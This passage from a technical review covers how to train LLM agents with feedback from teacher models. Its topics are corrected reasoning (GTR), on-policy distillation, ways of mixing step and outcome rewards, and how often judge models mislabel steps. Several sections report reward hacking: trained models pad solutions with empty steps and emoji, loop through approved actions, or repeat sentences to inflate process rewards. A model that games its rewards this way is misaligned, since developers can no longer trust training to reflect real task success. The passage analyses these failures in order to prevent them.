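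Reinforcement learning on these rewards alone made the agent's reasoning worse, and it began to write almost the same thoughts whatever cards were on the table. In one attempt it kept proposing a number it could not legally play, with the same justification each time. In a visual version of ALFWorld, it repeatedly wrote that the image was uninformative and that it should look around. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It also happened with a 13-billion-parameter model and when they doubled training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps. It was rare in simpler card games, most of which take no more than five steps.

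They blame the reward, which depends only on the action and leaves the reasoning unsupervised. This is plausible but incomplete, since many language models learn to reason well from outcome rewards alone. The low success rate probably matters too, because an agent that nearly always fails gets many penalties for bad moves and almost no examples of reasoning that led to a good one.

In GTR, short for guided thought reinforcement, GPT-4o acts as the corrector. At each step it reads the picture, the current formula and the agent's reasoning. It checks whether the agent recognized the cards, whether the intended formula works, and whether the chosen move fits that formula. It then approves the reasoning or writes a corrected version. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

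$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\text{action}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{corrected reasoning})$$

The first term is reinforcement learning by PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The second is supervised imitation of the corrected text, so the correction never becomes a reward. As in a cold start, the agent copies the teacher's wording, but it does so throughout training.

| Agent or training method | Success on Points24 (%) |
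|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2.5 |
| Imitation of corrected reasoning only | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o with the formula tool | 13.5 |
| GTR | 17.5 |

The trained agent did better than the model that corrected it, but an agent trained by imitation alone did not. The success rates are low partly because some sets of four cards cannot make 24.

Wei and colleagues also tried a judge that gave the reasoning a numerical score instead of rewriting it. The agent's total reward rose somewhat, but its success rate did not. This is the most direct comparison of verdicts and corrections among the studies here. Corrections worked better for an agent that started out very weak, but that result may not hold for one that already succeeds half the time.

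The corrector, GPT-4o, relied largely on a function that lists every formula equal to 24 for the cards GPT-4o recognized. With it, GPT-4o in effect had the answer and turned it into reasoning the agent could copy. Without the function, GPT-4o solved only 2.5% of the games, and agents trained on its corrections did not improve. In a task without such a program, a corrector would have to solve the problem on its own.

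Three other ablations show how the method depends on its details:

- When the weight on imitation gradually fell during training, the agent did not reach the same success rate, and its reasoning seemed to slip back toward collapse. In this setting the teacher was needed throughout.
- GTR keeps all earlier corrections and samples from the whole collection, a technique called dataset aggregation. With only the latest corrections, the agent improved at first and then stalled.
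- When the agent imitated the corrector's actions as well as its reasoning, results were poor. GPT-4o sometimes approved reasoning that did not match the action, and imitation made it harder for the agent to learn from the environment that the action was wrong.

The last result is a good reason to use corrections for the reasoning and leave the choice of action to the environment's rewards.

Correcting every step is expensive. The table compares three correctors over a full training run on Points24:

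| Corrector | Success (%) | Approximate cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | $464 | 86 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.5 | $92 | 110 hours |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no result | $20 | 56 hours |

GPT-4o cost about three cents per step. The 72B model cost a fifth as much but used the formula tool less well, and the agent's success rate fell by almost two thirds. The 7B model could not follow the required format for corrections. Small models did well as judges in *CriticSearch* and *OpenClaw-RL*, so rewriting seems to demand more of a teacher than judging does. (A later method, GTR-Turbo, aims to avoid the cost of an external corrector.)

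On ALFWorld, GTR raised the success rate from 5.4% to 17.8% when the agent received only images. When the agent could also read a description of the scene, GTR did no better than reinforcement learning alone (21.0% against 21.7%). On this task the corrector seems mainly to have made up for the agent's poor recognition of images, so agents that work only with text may not see gains like those on Points24.

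### Using the teacher's probability for every token

On-policy distillation takes step-by-step feedback to its limit. The agent makes an attempt in its own words, and the teacher computes how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing. Nobody asks the teacher for a verdict. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of token y in context c as

$$A(c,y) = \log q(y\mid c) - \log \pi(y\mid c)$$

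where q is the teacher's probability and π is the agent's. The advantage is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the agent does.

Suppose the agent is about to pick something up at step 3 of the mug task. It gives the word "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "mug" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Writing "cup" then gets an advantage of −2.5, and writing "mug" gets +1.1. The agent is corrected at the exact word where it went wrong, even if every attempt at the task fails.

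*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) distinguishes two versions for agents. The trainer can use the formula above as a reward for the token the agent wrote, or train the agent to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens. The second version gives more information at each position but needs more data from the teacher. Both require the teacher's probabilities, so neither works with a teacher that returns only text.

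The teacher does not have to write anything, so it needs little computation for a model of its size. The method also needs no outcome, correct answer or list of tags. But it trains the agent to imitate the teacher. As *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026) points out, the reward is highest when the agent's distribution exactly matches the teacher's. Unless the trainer adds an outcome reward, nothing in the objective separates the teacher's skill from its habits of phrasing or its mistakes.

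The signal can also be unstable. If the teacher had given "cup" a probability of one in a million, the advantage would have been −13, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Long tasks make this worse. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher gives the agent's text steadily lower probabilities as an attempt goes on, and that longer training does not fix this. An agent that makes a few odd choices ends up in situations the teacher would rarely have reached, where the teacher's probabilities are a less reliable guide. The paper proposes Guided-OPD, in which the teacher writes some of the turns early in training and the agent gradually takes over all of them.

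In self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher after receiving additional information, such as a solution or a user's correction. This makes the problem of hindsight worse. If the teacher has read that the mug is in cabinet 4, it will give a high probability to going straight there, and the agent will learn to do so without having a reason to. *What and When to Distill* (2026) warns that directly imitating such a teacher can leak information the agent will not have, amplify the teacher's stylistic preferences and destabilize training.

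*OpenClaw-RL* uses self-distillation alongside its votes. When a user's reply contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge condenses it into a hint. The agent's own model then recomputes the probabilities of its response with the hint added to the context. Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users who had different style preferences, and counted the sessions a 4B agent needed before it met those preferences without being told. Distillation from hints alone took an average of 29.7 sessions, votes alone 14.1, and the two together 10.3. Many replies contain no usable correction, and on those turns only the votes supplied a signal.

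The details of the distillation mattered as much as the combination. The average was 31.0 sessions when the signal covered only the token the agent had written, and 10.3 when it covered the agent's four most probable tokens. Capping the log-probability difference also helped. In a tool-use experiment, responses kept growing during training, and half of them hit the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

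## Combining step rewards with the result of the task

Once a developer has turned the teacher's annotations into numbers, the trainer must combine them with the outcome reward, because each token gets only one multiplier in the update. With the same step scores, one formula for combining the two can slightly improve a model, while another can leave it worse than before training.

### When approved steps pay better than success

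The simplest method includes every step reward in the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0.1 for each step the teacher approves. An agent that succeeds in 12 approved steps receives 2.2. An agent that walks back and forth between two countertops until it reaches a limit of 50 steps receives 5.0 if the teacher approves every step. A teacher that judges each command by its immediate result could easily approve them all, since each command works.

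In a group with two successful attempts and two that loop, the average reward is 3.6. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the successes an advantage of −1.4 and the loops +1.4, so the agent learns to loop. Discounting doesn't solve this, since at 0.95 per step the loop's return is still 1.85, compared with 1.49 for the success.

Lowering the reward per step helps only partly. Below about 0.026 per step, 50 approved steps without success bring less total reward than the 12-step success. But at any positive rate, an agent that takes 38 extra approved steps before succeeding gets more reward than one that finishes directly.

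In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, adding a process reward model's scores to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to fill its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually with single words and emoji. One of these solutions had a return of 146, although success had a weight of only 5.

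Dividing the total by the number of steps makes the loop worth 0.1 and the success 1.1, but an agent can still raise its average by repeating whatever kind of step scores highest. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, the padded version scored higher than the original under length normalization.

### Normalizing and weighting the two parts

If the trainer adds the two kinds of reward first and normalizes the sum, the kind that varies more will dominate. It can instead normalize each kind separately and then mix them:

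$$A_i = (1-w)\,\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + w\,\frac{S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Here R is the outcome reward, S is the attempt's total step reward and w is the weight on S. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for GRPO that weights the outcome and step rewards equally and credits each token only with the step rewards still to come.

In the group with two loops, the outcome part is +1 for the successes and −1 for the loops, and the step part is the reverse. With equal weights they cancel, and the agent learns nothing from this group. With w = 1/4, the successes get +0.5. Separate normalization keeps the step rewards from outweighing the outcome, but the step part is still higher for the loops.

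Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any change in the size of the reward per step. Giving 0.01 instead of 0.1 shrinks the differences between attempts and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. A developer who wants the teacher to have less influence has to lower w instead.

When every attempt in a group succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in the step rewards. Suppose four successful attempts contain 12, 12, 12 and 13 approved steps. The outcome part is zero, and the step part (before weighting) is +1.73 for the longest attempt and −0.58 for the others. One additional approved step then counts for more than an ordinary success did in the first group. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, because the differences stay below 0.1.

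Gao and colleagues also tried normalized step scores. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the training data and 12.4% after five, so normalization delayed the failure without preventing it.

Sometimes no mixture of step and outcome rewards helps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that judge models, rules that matched intermediate values, and weighted mixtures of step and outcome rewards all failed to provide a useful training signal across three model sizes and two datasets. Plausible step rewards were specific to the task and differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

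### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The looping problem is older than language models. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of step reward that cannot cause this. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. A step from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

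$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount per step. The theorem is that the best policies with this reward are exactly the best policies without it. For tasks that end, the proof takes one line. Over an attempt that passes through situations s₀ to s_T, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

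If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the mug task, the potential might be 0 at the start, 0.3 while the agent holds the mug, and 0.6 once the mug is cool. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.3 by picking up the mug and loses 0.3 by putting it back, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. The potential has to return to zero at the final step, even when the agent runs out of turns. Otherwise, in the attempt where the agent cooled the mug and then wandered until the turn limit, it would keep 0.6 despite failing.

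Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that learn a value for each action, these rewards leave the goal unchanged and produce the same updates as starting with better initial values.

Under GRPO, potential-based step rewards may have no effect. With no discounting and zero potential at the end, each attempt's total reward becomes Rᵢ − Φ(s₀), where Rᵢ is its reward for the task result and Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so their rewards and the group average shift by the same constant. The standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage stays the same.

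The potential matters only if the trainer gives credit step by step. From step t onward, the remaining terms add up to −Φ(s_t), so the credit for that step is the final result minus the potential of the agent's situation at that step. If the potential estimates the chance of success, it acts as a baseline that changes during the attempt. Say the chance is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 once the mug is cool. In a failed attempt, the first step gets −0.5 and the wandering after cooling gets −0.9. In a successful one, the first step gets +0.5 and the steps after cooling get +0.1. As with any baseline, a bad estimate makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average.

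Crediting each step only with its own change in potential would give the agent an immediate reward for cooling the mug. However, later terms would no longer cancel an error in the potential, so the agent could learn the error.

### Why the theorem does not protect a teacher's verdicts

A verdict usually describes an action, so it need not be a difference of a potential, which depends only on the situation. If verdicts were such differences, then without discounting any two routes between the same situations would earn the same total, and a loop would earn zero. At 0.1 per approval, the direct route through the mug task earns 0.6, but the ten-step route earns 0.7 if the teacher also approves putting the cup back. Each round trip between the countertops earns 0.2. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward outside their form can change the best policy unless something more is known about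 the environment.

One objection is that a language model's situation includes all the text so far, so it never returns to the same situation. The potential could then be the total step reward collected up to that point. Any verdict based only on the past would fit the formula, except at the end, where the potential must return to zero. The trainer would have to deduct everything the steps had earned, and the looping agent would lose its 5.0. The usual formulas make no such deduction, and if they did, the step rewards would cancel out of GRPO's group comparison.

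When every step in an attempt shares one advantage, step rewards can change the average update only by changing the objective, which then includes the teacher's mistakes.

A developer who wants the theorem's guarantee could ask the teacher how likely the agent is to succeed from the current situation, instead of whether the last step was good. The answers would form a potential, and the trainer could use them as the changing baseline described above. This follows from the mathematics, but the experiments below don't test it.

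### Capping and differencing step scores

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit how much a model can collect from step scores. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k' = \min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

Good steps get a reward of 0 and bad steps get a negative reward, so the loop of approved steps has a total reward of 0. Delta replaces each step's score with that score minus the next step's score, and drops the score of the last step. The rewards from any earlier step to the end then add up to that step's original score. If every score is 0.1, the total reward is 0.1 for the loop and 1.1 for the success.

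Delta looks like a potential difference but has the opposite sign, and a step's return still includes the score for the action taken at that step. Delta therefore limits the reward but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It also depends on step-by-step credit, because a trainer that used only each attempt's total would be left with the first step's score.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most probable next token.

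| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Success only | 30.6 |
| Success and raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2 |
| Success and Clip | 30.3 |
| Success and Delta | 30.7 |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

Both methods prevented the collapse. The gain over training on success alone was at most 0.9 points, so these results are much better evidence that adding step scores carelessly is harmful than that step scores are useful.

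Clip may also discourage agents from attempting difficult tasks. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an attempt succeeds half the time but includes eight steps penalized by 0.1 each. The expected reward is −0.3, while an agent that gives up immediately gets 0. The penalties have to be small enough that attempting the task has a higher expected reward than giving up.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

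Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself for the collapse. Their method, PURE, defines the return from a step as the lowest score from there to the end. Steps after the worst one get zero. In practice, the trainer reweights the scores

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

and then adds them up as usual. When the temperature T is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1. A loop of 50 steps that each score 0.1 is then worth about 0.1, however long it lasts.

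A process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K supplied step scores for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the step scores were summed, the model's performance collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. Using the minimum step score instead raised the average to 49.3 without rewards for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 48.3, and combining those rewards with the minimum step score raised it to 53.3, with answers supplied for only a tenth of the problems. On one of the benchmarks, training with step scores matched the accuracy of training on correct answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

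The combination's advantage is less secure than it looks from the average, because most of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0, compared with 45.4 for step scores alone and 45.3 for answers alone. The evidence is stronger for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where the combination still leads answers alone by 3.5 points when AMC23 is excluded. All these scores come from the best version saved during training, so they don't show any later decline.

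It is also unclear whether minimums suit agents, which can often undo a mistake. Suppose the teacher gives −0.5 for picking up the cup in the mug task, −0.1 for each wasted step and 0.1 for every other step. The minimum then assigns −0.5 to each of the first three steps, including the sensible walk to the countertop. The recovery and the pointless trip to the dining table both get nothing because they come after the worst step.

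### Paying for steps only when the task succeeds

Another option is to ignore the step rewards of failed attempts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming problems, where a computer can run the finished code against tests. A reward model scores the written reasoning between 0 and 1, and the trainer adds the score only if the code passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

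The format reward is 1 if the response has the required structure. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across several coding benchmarks when trained with the combined reward, compared with 54.9% when trained on format and tests alone.

When they added the reasoning score regardless of the test results, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the model's performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than counting it only when all tests passed. These comparisons ran for only 500 steps, but they are direct evidence that this condition mattered.

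With the gate, the failed loop earns nothing, but an agent can still raise its reward by padding a successful run if the trainer adds up step rewards. A success stretched to 50 approved steps would earn 6.0, compared with 2.2 for the direct one. ReCode avoids this by giving each response a single score, whatever its length. On one benchmark, its responses were 23.4% shorter than those of the model trained without reasoning scores. An agent developer could get the same protection by averaging the step rewards or capping their total.

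Gating also helps when every attempt in a group succeeds, since the teacher's scores can still separate better reasoning from worse. But it gives no credit to good steps in failed attempts, so a group in which every attempt fails gets no step rewards. This removes much of the reason for having a teacher when the agent rarely succeeds.

*Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses verdicts on individual steps only in failed attempts. A judge compares each step with a reference solution. If the step is valid, the trainer reduces its penalty in proportion to its similarity to the reference. For example, if the failed attempt has an advantage of −1, a valid step with a similarity of 0.8 gets −0.2. The adjusted advantage can't be positive, because Peng and colleagues want to avoid rewarding plausible steps that don't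 lead to a solution.

The judge's preferences still affect training. A useless step that is equally common in successes (+1) and failures (−1) normally receives an average credit of zero. If the judge calls the step valid and reduces its penalty in failures to −0.2, the average rises to +0.4, so the agent will come to prefer it to an equally useless step that the judge calls invalid. The method also has no effect on groups in which every attempt fails, because the advantage it multiplies is zero.

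### Choosing a formula and watching the training curves

If a program can check the result and the agent already succeeds fairly often, a gated and capped step reward is a sensible starting point. If the agent almost always fails, the trainer has to use step rewards from failed attempts and should keep the total for each attempt below the value of a success. With a success worth 1 and a limit of 50 steps, that means less than 0.02 per step. A developer who wants to speed up learning without changing the goal should use a potential and give credit step by step.

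Any of these formulas can fail while the combined reward rises, so the developer needs to plot success, step reward and the number of steps per attempt separately.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add step rewards to the return | attempts get longer while success stalls or falls | seen in mathematics by Gao and colleagues |
| Subtract the group's average reward per step | attempts shrink to one enormous step | seen in mathematics by Cheng and colleagues |
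| Take the minimum | the lowest step score rises while success drops sharply | seen in mathematics by Cheng and colleagues, without outcome rewards |
| Normalize the step part separately | updates stay large in groups where every attempt succeeds, and success slips | inferred |
| Use penalties only | more attempts end early, with fewer penalties and fewer successes | inferred |
| Pay only after success | step scores approach their maximum while the share of groups that fail completely stays the same | inferred |
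| Use a potential | the added rewards have different totals for attempts at the same task, which means there is a bug | follows from the theorem |

Developers can't rely on spotting these signs by eye. In one run with doubled step rewards, Cheng and colleagues saw no highly repetitive answers among those marked correct until training step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. They were saving the model every 50 steps, so a developer who wants to lose less work needs to save more often and use a program that stops the run automatically.

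## Measuring the teacher's labelling errors before training

Before training, a developer can estimate how often a teacher mislabels steps by having people label a sample of them and comparing those labels with the teacher's. Several research groups published such comparisons in 2026, and their results show roughly what to expect from general-purpose models.

### How well models label agent steps

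*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks. In some tasks the agent answers questions by searching, and in others it calls software functions or deals with a customer under a company's rules. People labelled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as repeating a failed action unchanged. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.

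Two trained annotators independently labeled the steps of each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Some of a teacher's apparent errors will therefore be matters of opinion. But three strong models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) matched the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which is too low for differences of opinion to explain.

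The annotators could see those three models' labels while labelling. To check whether this had influenced them, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels. This group agreed with the original annotators' labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the influence was small, but the 89.1% may be slightly too high because both annotators had seen the same model labels.

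Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In the mug task, if the agent had cooled the wrong cup and carried it to the shelf, each of those steps would have got −1, even though each command would have worked. The agent put the cup back instead, so only step 3 gets −1, and the correction gets +1.

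This rule can multiply a teacher's errors, since one false alarm may result in penalties for everything that follows. Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having judges choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. It rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the changes are seven, three and two questions, and only the first is large enough to take seriously.

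The table shows results for eight of the 20 judges tested. The last column gives the share of attempts in which the judge found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none.

| Judge | All steps (%) | GAIA steps (%) | First mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, reasoning | 81.6 | 79.7 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 69.3 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 61.8 | 55.2 |
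| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 63.2 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4 | 36.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

Labeling every step +1 would score about 63%, based on the benchmark's counts of good and bad steps. Eight of the 20 models scored lower. Small models of the kind often used as cheap judges did especially badly on GAIA, where the tasks are harder.

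Fan and colleagues publish a full breakdown of the labelling errors made by Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the 30B Qwen model. Both gave +1 too often, the Qwen model more so, and both had the most trouble with neutral steps. Fan and colleagues describe this as difficulty telling neutral steps from errors, but the models also labelled many neutral steps as good. A search, for example, may look useful when the agent runs it but turn out to be pointless only because the agent never uses the result. In training, labelling exploration as an error discourages the agent from exploring, while labelling wasted steps as good encourages more of them.

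Newer models show a similar bias on longer tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on agents that operate desktop computers, often for hundreds of steps. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and asked four questions about each step. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, read each attempt in a single request. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even when one is rare.

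| Question about the step | Second human annotator | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it address? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal, but much worse at judging whether a step made progress, which is the question closest to a process reward. It also marked too few subgoals as infeasible. It did so in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people, so it caught at most about a third of the cases people marked. With reasoning turned off, it marked 9.7% as infeasible, so more reasoning doesn't reduce every kind of error.

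### Why a high detection rate can mislead

A judge may flag most faulty attempts only because it flags most attempts of any kind. To account for this, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly, and a program made 300 faulty attempts, each with one mistake inserted into a correct run, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Because each faulty attempt had a correct version, Mohammadi could subtract the judge's flag rate on the correct versions from its rate on the faulty ones.

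| Judge | Faulty attempts flagged | Clean attempts flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

(The last column isn't exactly the difference between the other two, because it covers only the 251 faulty attempts whose clean versions the judges also read.)

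The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 attempts. It had the highest detection rate of the three, but its verdicts were no help in telling which attempts were faulty. The judge that saw only the reply had a similar problem with faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but flagged their clean versions just as often.

The 14B judge that checked every step did much better, but it missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies. It caught one of the four wordings every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

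It also did worse on mistakes an agent made by itself than on inserted ones. When Qwen2.5-14B ran the support desk, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty attempts out of 60. The same model, told to check every step, flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47, a difference in flagging rates of about 0.38. The figure is rough because the sample is small, the checker misses some kinds of fault, and the model was judging its own work. Still, it suggests that a test with inserted mistakes can make a teacher look better than it will be in training.

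### What errors do to the reward

Suppose a teacher gives a reward of 1 to each step it accepts and 0 to each step it rejects. It accepts good steps with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and bad steps with probability FPR (the false positive rate). On average, a good step earns TPR and a bad one earns FPR, so the gap between them is

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Youden's index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). Mohammadi's paired difference measures it for whole attempts, because the difference in flag rates is (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) = TPR − FPR.

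If a share g of the agent's steps is good, the average reward is FPR + gJ. Subtracting this average gives the advantages:

$$A_{\text{good}} = (1-g)\,J \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -g\,J$$

When J is positive, training makes good steps more likely and bad steps less likely. When J is zero, the step rewards have no effect on average. When J is negative, training favors bad steps.

For example, a teacher that accepts 90% of good steps and 40% of bad ones has J = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If half the steps are good, a good step gets an average advantage of +0.25 and a bad one −0.25. A perfect teacher would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the agent learns in the right direction at about half the speed.

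Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding result for GRPO, with whole answers instead of steps. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the gap between good and bad answers becomes J/σ. The effect of the teacher's errors then also depends on how many steps are good:

| Good steps | Accepted steps that are bad | Gap compared with a perfect teacher, no division | Gap with division by σ |
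|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 31% | 50% | 52% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 42% |

In the first row, four out of five accepted steps are bad, but the agent still learns in the right direction because the teacher accepts good steps at a higher rate than bad ones. It learns slowly, though, and dividing by σ slows it further.

J is more informative than accuracy. If 90% of an agent's steps are good, a teacher that approves everything is 90% accurate but has J = 0. An overall J can still hide errors concentrated on one kind of step, for which J may be negative.

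### Experiments with noisy rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly changing the test results. Each row below is the average of five runs of 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
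| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. The theory also predicts that, for any positive J, the model will eventually reach the same accuracy as with perfect rewards. The experiment doesn't test this, because the runs ended while the noisier ones were still behind. Whether or not they would have caught up, a developer with a fixed budget gets a worse model from noisier rewards.

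At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues say their theory of late training supports this, but it predicts faster progress for the judge that never rejects a correct answer, and that judge did worse. Their J/σ formula explains the result better. When 13% of answers are correct, it gives a gap of 1.55 for a judge that only makes false rejections and 0.68 for one that only makes false acceptances. With groups of eight answers, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. When 90% of answers are correct, the order reverses. An agent whose steps are mostly sound may therefore lose more from false rejections, at least when the trainer divides by σ.

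Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong reference answers harm training more than earlier studies suggested. Those studies had reported that models could learn almost as much from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in one such dataset were right. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the remaining wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for the format of its answers. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points.

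Human mistakes in a dataset of database queries caused similar damage. In a sample of 600 examples, 372 needed correction. Training on the corrected version improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Rad and colleagues changed test results at random for each attempt, so their errors partly cancel out over many attempts at the same problem. A wrong reference answer causes the same error on every attempt. The correct answer is never rewarded and some wrong answer always is, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive on average across the dataset.

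Whether a teacher's errors are random or repeated therefore matters. Mohammadi's results suggest that at least one type of error is repeated. When the 14B judge voted three times on each attempt, the majority vote missed 42 of the 50 false promises, and all three votes were wrong in 32 of those 42 cases. More votes would help little with errors like these.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to correct for known error rates. Backward correction changes the rewards so that, on average, they equal the rewards that error-free labels would give. If TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.4, a developer could subtract 0.4 from each reward and divide by 0.5. Accepted answers would then earn 1.2 and rejected ones −0.8, which averages to 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. GRPO's normalization cancels this simple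 version if the error rates are the same throughout a group. Forward correction reweights the updates instead and needs only the rate of false rejections.

Cai and colleagues report that both methods improved mathematical reasoning, whether the errors were artificial or real, and that forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from forward correction, even when they supplied the true noise rates for a dataset in which half the answers were wrong. On the database queries, one model did significantly worse with forward correction than with ordinary GRPO. The likely reason is that the method assumes random errors with fixed rates, while the errors in Zhu and Kang's data depended on the problem.

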